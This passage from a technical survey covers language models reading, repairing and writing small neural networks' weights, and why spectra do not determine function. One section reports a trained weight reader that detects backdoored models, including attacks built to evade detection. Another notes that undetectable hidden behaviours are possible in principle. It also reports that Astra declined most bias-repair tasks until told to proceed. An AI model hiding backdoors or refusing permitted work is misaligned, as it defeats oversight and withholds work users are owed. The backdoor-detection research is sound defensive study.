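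Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* has the cleanest test of what memory contributes. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 and found that the last layer's weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard label order, those four outputs are vehicles and the other six are animals.

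Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy the same. Claude found the group at its new positions but still named the classes in the standard order, so it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For instance, it took automobile and truck for deer and horse. This was a single attempt, but it shows that Claude got the grouping from the weights and the names from its memory of CIFAR-10.

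Memory can mislead a model reading a network's weights, even when that network works almost perfectly. Claude mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. It noticed that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, and called that output "frog". The feature responds most to trees, and output 4 is the class for trees.

A language model can also use prior knowledge to diagnose a network correctly from a number. Ahmed stopped one network's training after three updates, and Claude inferred that there had been about three from a stored statistic called the running variance. This statistic starts at 1, and by default each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of a newly measured one. If the measured values are small, three updates leave about 0.9³ = 0.729, and many of the stored values were close to this.

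### How much can a model calculate without tools?

To test whether Astra could work out what an unfamiliar network computes, rather than just recognise a known pattern, Liu and Yang trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship that Astra couldn't guess from medical knowledge, such as a risk that rises only when two unnamed laboratory values are both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted the relationship as recovered if the formula had it in the right direction and at least half as strong as in the network.

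| Weights in the network | Recovered without tools | Recovered with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| 2,817 | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 12 of 12 |

The "calculator" ran Python code with the network already loaded. Without the calculator, results for the 3,457-weight networks varied widely between attempts. In Astra's formula, the strength of the two-value relationship ranged from zero to 2.4 times its true value.

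In the failed attempts, Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculation it had planned. It fell back on the network's slope at one typical patient, which it calculated correctly. A slope can't represent this kind of relationship, as the planted rule shows:

```
planted rule:               1.6 · s(a) · s(b),   where s rises from 0 to 1 around the value 5
slope at a = b = 5:         0.4 per unit, for each value
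straight-line formula:      0.4 + 0.4 (a − 5) + 0.4 (b − 5)
```

When b is 2, raising a from 2 to 8 has almost no effect under the planted rule but adds 2.4 under the straight-line formula. The formula treats the two values as separate risks, so it leaves out the relationship between them.

For very small networks, Astra seemed to work out the function. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden neurons of two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which leaves the function unchanged. Astra recovered the same relationships at nearly the same strength. If it had only recognised a familiar arrangement of numbers, its answers should have got worse.

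### Analysis with code

A model that can run code is no longer limited by mental arithmetic, but it can still fall back on its assumptions. In the character-model experiment, the researchers removed the embedding and unembedding, so nothing in the remaining weights identified a character. Claude's choices included the strongest copying head in all 15 of Kundu's runs. Claude multiplied the heads' matrices together, much as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021.

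Claude did much worse at naming the text the models had learned from, which was Python code, romanised Japanese or English. It answered "English" in all 15 runs. It had estimated that the Python model's text used about 75–100 different characters and that the other two models' texts used 26–38. The difference was a useful clue, but Claude took every estimate as a sign of English and never considered romanised Japanese. Astra had named the right language in all six attempts, though Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that its stated confidence was only 48–62%, with three candidates to choose from.

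The sycophancy test had the opposite result. Astra failed to pick the sycophantic model from the weights in four attempts, while Claude succeeded in six of six. The sycophantic models had learned to give whichever answer the user suggested. Claude checked how strongly each head copied answer labels such as "A" and "3", and chose the model whose late heads copied them more. This check required the embedding matrix and vocabulary, which Kundu supplied. It is unclear whether Astra had them, so the two results don't show which model reads weights better.

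The six successes came from only three pairs of models, each tried twice, so they are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. Random guessing would pick the right model in all three pairs one time in eight. Claude also knew that one model in each pair was sycophantic, and judging a single model with nothing to compare it with would be harder.

Given attention patterns from prompts it had written, Claude again picked the right model, and it located the behaviour more convincingly than it had from weights alone. It named heads that attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model, and Kundu confirmed this on 200 new prompts in all six runs. The heads Claude had named from weights alone failed the same test, although they may still copy labels in the way it described.

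### Writing programs as weights

A language model can change a network successfully without understanding what it learned. Kundu gave Claude a network that was failing to drive a car up a hill. Claude correctly worked out that the network always pushed right, although the car's engine was too weak to climb directly. All five of Claude's edits made the car reach the top at least 99.9% of the time, but they did this by adding a textbook rule, pushing in the direction the car is already moving, which overrode what the network had learned. Given a network that made a spacecraft hover without landing, Claude rebuilt a standard landing program from memory inside it. The best edit raised the success rate from 0% to 85.6%, compared with 80.3% for the standard program itself.

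Astra's Breakout network is a purer case because its weights all started at zero. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in one reply, and the network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a PPO network trained for 500 million steps. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), this appears to be the first time a general-purpose model has written such a network from scratch without special training.

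Maier explains that Astra designed a program that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated the program into weights. He considers this a real ability, but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. This work lacks a comparison with the same program written as ordinary code.

A larger benchmark supports the distinction between designed and learned weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) covers 210 tasks in which a model must create, modify or analyse small networks, with at most 50 runs of each. Astra passed 83% of the 1,461 test cases, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer. Nearly all of its failures involved learned weights and real data that it hadn't seen. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better, so this limitation may be temporary.

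### Repairing Qwen

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers warn that it tends to get stuck in loops in this mode. In the tests by Takehi and colleagues, 93% of its answers to MATH-500 problems reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, report that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra confirmed it by inspecting Qwen's answers. It then wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction r associated with looping. Finally, it subtracted this direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two feed-forward layers, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. With a for a layer's neuron activations and c for the amount subtracted from each neuron:

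```
output of the edited layer = W_out a − (c · a) r
```

Wang and colleagues point out that this is a form of activation steering, because it pushes the residual stream along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the current activations. The edit to the weights is a rank-one ΔW in each layer. Astra's output direction came from comparing texts, so finding it did not require the singular vectors of W.

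The edit cut the share of answers that reached the limit to 33% and raised Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Astra had only one run at each budget of forward passes, and with 25 passes instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The edit therefore removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge.

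Several very different changes work about as well. Claude's edits in Kundu's replication all acted on the output. They scaled the final normalisation, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, and changed the scores of "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to choose which weights to change. These edits worked mainly by adding a constant to the residual stream, and adding three fixed vectors to the original model was just as effective.

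Qwen uses thinking mode by default, and the simplest option is to switch it off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test of the unedited model with thinking mode off.

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7–7.9% |
| Sampling temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 19.6% |
| Thinking mode off | 44–52% |
| Astra's edit | 48.1% (52.1% when Syed repeated it) |
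| Claude's edits with 10, 25 and 50 forward passes | 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% |
| Only the scaling from Claude's edits | 20.9–22.1% |
| Syed's gradient-based edits | 45.6–45.7% |
| Astra's edit plus one of Syed's at half strength | 62.2% |

The scaling alone accounts for about a third of Claude's gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of its gain on IFEval. Syed's edits also scored much higher than Astra's at shorter token limits, with 39.5% compared to 6.7% at 4,096 tokens.

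Edits at many different points can break the loops, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor found the loops' cause in the weights. Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have used much the same procedure as Astra. That seems right, though it is still notable that a language model carried it out.

### A model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special training for these tasks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The Qwen model receives each row of a weight matrix as a vector in place of a word, with a label for the matrix it came from.

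The researchers first trained the reader to predict a small transformer's output on a given input. When the reader had to calculate the whole feed-forward part in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45%. Ignoring the feed-forward weights would have given 45.1%, because the residual stream carries part of the answer past them. They then split the calculation so the reader did five matrix multiplications one at a time and ordinary code did the rest. Accuracy rose to 99% on transformers the reader had never seen.

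This shows that a language model can learn to calculate with unfamiliar weights. It doesn't explain what the weights mean, and ordinary code could have done the multiplications exactly.

The second, more practical use is detecting backdoors. The researchers trained a reader on models with ten kinds of harmless defect and no backdoors, teaching it to answer questions such as whether a model has dead neurons. They tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. Suspicious answers from the reader to 13 questions about a model raised that model's anomaly score.

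They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three backdoored models score 9, 6 and 4 and three clean ones score 7, 3 and 2, the backdoored model scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

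The reader scored 0.93 on a standard backdoor, whose trigger is a token at the start of the input. On a mixture of four kinds of attack, including some designed to escape detection, it scored 0.81. Its scores for the four kinds ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, while those of the best hand-made statistic ranged from 0.45 to 0.93.

The reader had to flag 20% of the clean models to catch 94% of the standard backdoors, so most of its alarms would be false where backdoors are rare. It also seems to detect statistical traces of a backdoor rather than follow how the backdoor works. Starting its training from the reader that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. The method has not yet worked on anything near the size of a real language model, and feeding in every weight becomes impractical once a model has more than a few million.

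### When does it help to have the weights?

Liu and Yang also gave Astra a version of the calculator that returned only a network's predictions, not its weights. Astra recovered the planted relationships just as accurately. They then tested a network trained on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three attempts with the weights and all three without them. A short script found nearly the same group in under a second, but its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

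The instructions given to Astra mattered more than access to the weights. When the weights were in the prompt and its only general instruction was to answer the user's request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a bias. When Liu and Yang told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24. Some apparent failures to read weights may therefore be refusals to guess.

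In these experiments, language models without tools could tell from the weights which inputs matter, which outputs belong together, roughly how long training lasted, and the whole function of some networks with a few hundred weights. They drew on prior knowledge for most of the names they gave to games, datasets and classes, and for many of the controllers they wrote. They needed code to analyse larger networks reliably, and the successful repairs of Qwen also relied on running code.

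Predictions were enough for Liu and Yang's networks because the networks have at most 20 inputs and their outputs change smoothly. A backdoor is harder to find from predictions. If its trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, too many to try. Reading the weights could in principle reveal the backdoor without the trigger. *Weight Oracles* addresses this case, but so far only in very small transformers.

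## Why do singular values and subspaces not determine what a model learned?

Multiplying the singular values and singular vectors of each of a model's matrices back together gives the original weights, so the full decomposition loses no information. But studies of spectra or subspaces keep only part of it, such as the singular values or the space that the strongest directions span, and they usually look at one matrix at a time. As a result, models that behave identically can have different spectra or subspaces, and models that behave differently can have the same ones.

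### One function, many spectra

A head's value and output matrices affect the rest of the model only through their product, W_O W_V. One can therefore replace W_V by A W_V and W_O by W_O A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, and the two changes cancel. Suppose a head has two internal dimensions and both matrices start as the identity:

```
             before        after, with A = diag(10, 0.1)
W_V          | 1  0 |      | 10   0   |
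             | 0  1 |      | 0    0.1 |

W_O          | 1  0 |      | 0.1  0   |
             | 0  1 |      | 0    10  |

W_O W_V      | 1  0 |      | 1    0   |
             | 0  1 |      | 0    1   |
```

The head's output is the same as before for every input, but the stable rank of its value matrix falls from 2 to 1.0001, so the head now seems to use almost only the first coordinate of its input.

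One can choose A to give a head's value matrix any positive singular values. If W_V = UΣVᵀ and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, then A = DΣ⁻¹Uᵀ turns W_V into DVᵀ, whose singular values are the diagonal entries of D. One could therefore make the spectrum flat or heavy-tailed without changing the model's predictions. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the two matrices is identifiable from attention's outputs.

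Queries and keys allow a similar change, because they affect attention only through their dot products. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes both changes, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that whole heads can be reordered. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 internal dimensions each, so A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries per head. Across all heads, the value and output weights can change in about 590,000 independent ways without changing the function, and the query and key weights can change in as many again.

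In a feed-forward layer with gate, up and down matrices, multiplying a neuron's up weights by 100 and dividing its down weights by 100 leaves the layer's output unchanged. (The gate weights have to stay as they are, because their result goes through a non-linear function.) The rescaled neuron would usually dominate the up matrix and create a new top singular direction. Compared with the original matrix, this direction would look like an intruder dimension, and ΔW would be large, even though the model had no further training.

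Normalisation also allows two files of the same model to have different singular values. Each time the model normalises the residual stream, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) shows that one can multiply these gains into the next weight matrix and set them all to 1 without changing the function. If the matrix is the identity and the gains are 5 and 1, its singular values change from 1 and 1 to 5 and 1. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that some compression methods rescale or rotate matrices in such ways.

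Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many recent models use to represent word order, limits these changes. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change to the query and key matrices must be compatible with these rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only compatible rotations are those within each pair. Rescaling each pair is also allowed, so a head with 128 dimensions has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. RoPE doesn't restrict changes to the value and output matrices.

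The other limit is that query heads can share a key and value head. In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share each one, so all four have to use the same A.

### Quantities that stay the same

Training favours some sets of weights over other, equivalent ones. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the original pair of matrices above and about 200 for the rewritten pair. Training with weight decay should therefore favour the original, balanced pair. Kim checked eight published models and found that paired matrices were already close in size. Rescaling them by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would have made them equal in size. So the spectrum of a single matrix can be good evidence about how training went, even though it doesn't determine what the matrix does.

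Claims about function are better based on quantities that are the same for all equivalent weights. Han and colleagues describe a *quotient space*, which treats all weight settings connected by symmetries as one point. A measure of function should have a single value at each point, as the products W_O W_V and (without RoPE) W_QᵀW_K do.

He and Cao found that the singular values of W_O grew by a factor of about 1.4 in the reasoning models. A matching decrease in W_V would have cancelled this growth, but the singular values of W_V hardly changed. The product of the two matrices must therefore have grown, so the function itself changed.

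Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, goes further and predicts a head's role from such a quantity. It measures how much RoPE can alter a head's attention scores:

```
G(Δ) = W_Qᵀ Rot(Δ) W_K
ρ = average over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, ... of  ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²
```

Rot(Δ) is the rotation for two tokens Δ positions apart, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If ρ is zero, the distance between two tokens doesn't affect the head's scores at any of the distances tested.

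*Induction heads* look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They match tokens by content, so they should have a low ρ. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and induction strength was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by ρ, depending on the model. In Mistral-7B, they were in the lowest 30%, or about 300 of its 1,024 heads, so ρ narrows the search for induction heads but does not identify them.

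Bento stresses that ρ measures what a head could do, and that a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given input. Adding the same amount to all of a query's attention scores can also change ρ, even though it leaves the attention, and so the head's function, unchanged. Bento expects weight decay to keep such additions small.

### One spectrum, many functions

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. The rest of the information is in the matrices of singular vectors, U and V, which the singular values don't constrain.

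Two attention heads can have the same singular values and subspaces but opposite effects. Suppose one head has W_O W_V = I, so it adds a copy of whatever it attends to, and another has W_O W_V = −I, so it subtracts that copy. Both products have the same input and output subspaces, and all their singular values are 1. If tokens have similar embedding and unembedding vectors, the first head makes the attended token more likely to come next, and the second makes it less likely.

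An experiment with real language models shows how little the spectrum has to change during learning. Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, trained models with Llama's architecture while holding the singular values of their weight matrices fixed. They wrote each matrix as

```
W = R₁ W₀ R₂
```

where W₀ is a random matrix that never changes, and training adjusts only R₁ and R₂, which rotate its output and input directions. Apart from small numerical errors, W keeps the singular values of the random matrix. The table compares the perplexity of these models on held-out web text with that of models trained in the ordinary way with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

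| Parameters | Training tokens | AdamW | Fixed singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 30 billion | 26.68 | 25.37 |
| 130 million | 40 billion | 20.82 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 40 billion | 16.78 | 15.95 |
| 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 14.73 | 13.70 |

The models with fixed singular values did better at every size. Their spectra should have almost no outliers relative to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which would wrongly suggest that these matrices had learned nothing.

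In another run, Qiu and colleagues set every singular value to 1, so the SVD had no strongest direction to interpret. The 60-million-parameter model still reached a perplexity of 27.29, only slightly worse than with AdamW.

Spectra can still be useful for studying ordinary models, because ordinary training changes them in regular ways. A missing outlier in a model trained with AdamW may be a sign that something went wrong. But the spectrum also depends on the optimizer, and in the same study Muon produced more even spectra than AdamW. Outliers and heavy tails are common after ordinary training, but learning does not require them.

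The spectrum can still affect how well training works. When the 60-million-parameter model was trained from four random starting spectra, its final perplexity ranged from 25.37 to 27.29.

### Large gains and important directions

How much a large singular value matters depends on how often inputs along its direction arrive and how large they are. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. The output along u_i is σ_i times the amount of input along v_i, so:

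```
variance of the output along u_i  =  σ_i² · v_iᵀ C v_i

gain 10, input variance 0.001:   100 × 0.001 = 0.1
gain 1,  input variance 1:         1 × 1     = 1
```

The direction with a tenth of the gain contributes ten times as much variance to the output. Keeping only the largest singular value would therefore discard most of the output variance on these inputs.

Compression tests this directly, because it requires choosing which directions to discard. The usual method replaces each matrix with a product of two thin ones. Shrinking a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to 80% of its size this way means keeping 1,638 directions and discarding the other 60%. A plain SVD keeps the directions with the largest singular values, which gives the closest possible matrix of that rank. To take the inputs into account, one can instead apply the SVD to W C^(1/2), keep the largest singular values, and multiply the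 result by C^(−1/2). In the example, the two gains become 10 × √0.001 ≈ 0.32 and 1, so their order reverses.

*Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on Llama 2-7B and also tested weighting each output direction by how strongly it affects the final token scores. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is 5.47 for the original model.

| Directions chosen by | 80% of original size | 70% | 60% |
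|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of W alone | 19,438 | 31,062 | 44,495 |
| Gain and effect on the final scores | 21.8 | 81.9 | 290.0 |
| Gain and input covariance | 8.5 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| All three | 7.5 | 9.3 | 13.3 |

Within each column, every version stores the same number of weights. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The matrices closest to the originals produced a model not much better than this uniform guessing, or even worse, while slightly more distant matrices preserved most of the original model's ability.

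Which directions count as important depends on the text used to measure the weightings. When Kalle and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, the 80% model's perplexity was 7.5 on Wikipedia and 15.2 on general web text. When they used web text instead, with the same original model weights, the figures were 9.9 and 11.6.

It also depends on what counts as damage. One version of the method is designed to preserve the scores of all tokens equally, and another to preserve the predicted probabilities. For Llama 3-8B compressed to 70% of its size, preserving the scores gave lower perplexity on newspaper text (123.7 against 172.7), but preserving the probabilities gave slightly higher average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests (45.6% against 44.2%).

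Small singular values can matter too. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten groups by size and zeroed one group at a time. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle. They argue that because these matrices aren't square, none of their singular values start near zero, so training can store information by weakening a direction as well as by strengthening one.

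Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values, and warn that deleting these from an aligned model could undo its alignment. However, a model that loses singular values before fine-tuning can adapt to the loss during training, which could explain part of the difference. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is also weak evidence about alignment.

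Measuring C is the obvious remedy, and it takes little data. Kalle and colleagues used 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, and cutting this to 32 passages raised the perplexity of the 80% model only from 7.53 to 7.61. But an analysis that relies on C no longer uses the weights alone. C also changes when other parts of the model change. *AA-SVD* (2026) notes that compressing early layers shifts the inputs to later ones, so directions chosen for the original inputs may no longer be the right ones.

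### Functions that span several layers

Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream hold the numbers a and b, and a neuron has input weights (1, −1), so it responds to a − b. If its non-linear function is relu (zero for negative inputs), the neuron can serve at least two purposes:

```
output weights (0, 1):     second coordinate becomes  b + relu(a − b) = max(a, b)
output weights (−1, 0):    first coordinate becomes   a − relu(a − b) = min(a, b)
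```

The input matrix is the same in both cases, so its singular value and directions are too. Interpreting its direction as "compares a with b" would be correct but would not show whether the model then uses the larger number or the smaller one. Without the relu, the first version would copy a.

Later layers can also cancel earlier ones. If one block adds 5a to a coordinate and a later block subtracts 5a from it, each update is large, but together they leave the input to the layers after the second block unchanged.

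The same problem arises in compression research. *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that approximating each matrix as well as possible on its own doesn't give the best model, because the errors interact. Its method optimises at three levels, accounting for interactions within and across blocks, and each level roughly halves perplexity. Kalle and colleagues found that how many directions each layer keeps also matters. At 90% of its original size, Llama 3-8B had a perplexity of 22.4 on web text when all layers were cut equally, and 11.4 when the number for each layer was set by an existing allocation method. The uncompressed model scored 9.5.

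One response is to analyse matrices from different layers together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, multiplies the matrix through which an earlier component writes to the residual stream by the matrix through which a later one reads from it:

```
coupling = ‖Read · Write‖ / (‖Read‖ ‖Write‖)
```

For a head, Write is the product W_O W_V, so rewriting the head with a different A doesn't change the result. Coupling is high when the earlier component writes along directions that the later one amplifies. In effect, the weights of earlier components serve as a substitute for data about the later component's inputs.

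Wang computed this for every pair of components in seven models. In GPT-2 small, the strongest connections divided the heads into five groups, and one group of 30 heads contained all five of the known induction heads. To test that group, Wang fixed the heads' outputs at their average values and gave the model random tokens followed by an exact repetition. The model normally predicts the repetition much better than the first occurrence. Fixing the 30 heads removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, so the connections also identified other heads that contribute to copying.

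This is good evidence that weights from several layers can identify parts that work together. But Wang recognised the group's function from its induction heads, which earlier researchers' behavioural tests had made identifiable. Coupling also leaves out the non-linear functions, so it shows which components could communicate but not what they compute.

In theory, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network with a hidden behaviour that no efficient analysis will find, even if it examines the whole network.

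### Four tests for a claim about function

A null model has to fit the claim it is used to test. In Wang's study, 47% of the connections between heads in GPT-2 small were significantly stronger than those between randomly rotated matrices. This shows that training aligned the heads, but it is weak evidence that each of these connections has a role. Only 1,051 of 28,512 connections (3.7%) stood out when compared with other trained connections of the same type between layers equally far apart.

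To test whether a measurement of the weights depends only on the function the model computes, one can rewrite the model with different weights that compute the same function, confirm that its outputs haven't changed, and repeat the measurement. Kim did this for a common method that ranks attention heads by the size of their gradients. Multiplying a head's query weights by some factor and dividing its key weights by the same factor changes the gradients but not the predictions. In 66 such checks on the layers of text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three.

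Kim used gradients to choose 22 heads to delete from a classifier of film reviews. Deleting the heads chosen with the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, about chance. With the rewritten weights, four of the 22 chosen heads were different, and accuracy after deletion was 94.84%. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them gave the same top three in all 66 checks. Spectra could be tested in the same way, by rewriting the weights and checking whether the result changes. Any claim about a head's function that rests on the singular values of W_V alone would fail this test.

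A claim about function should predict what the model will do with inputs that weren't used to form the claim. For the neuron that responds to a − b, the input (5, 3) distinguishes the two functions, because the first version turns it into (5, 5) and the second into (3, 3). New inputs also expose descriptions that fit the first sample by luck. Most of the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights in Pythia-70M seem to have fit by luck.

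A causal edit tests a supposed mechanism by changing it, which should change the behaviour it explains and leave most other behaviour alone. Wang also used the couplings to choose two directions in the residual stream, supposedly critical for induction, and deleted them throughout the model. (For models with RoPE, Wang also used activations to choose them.) In Pythia-6.9B, this removed 89.5% of the copying advantage, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%.

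But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,400. A model that can hardly predict any text will also fail to copy. In GPT-2 large, the same kind of deletion removed 81.8% of the copying advantage and raised the loss by 1.3 nats. This effect is more selective, but it is still a serious loss of general ability. The comparison with random directions shows that the chosen directions matter a great deal to these models, but the damage to ordinary text makes it hard to say that they are specifically for induction.
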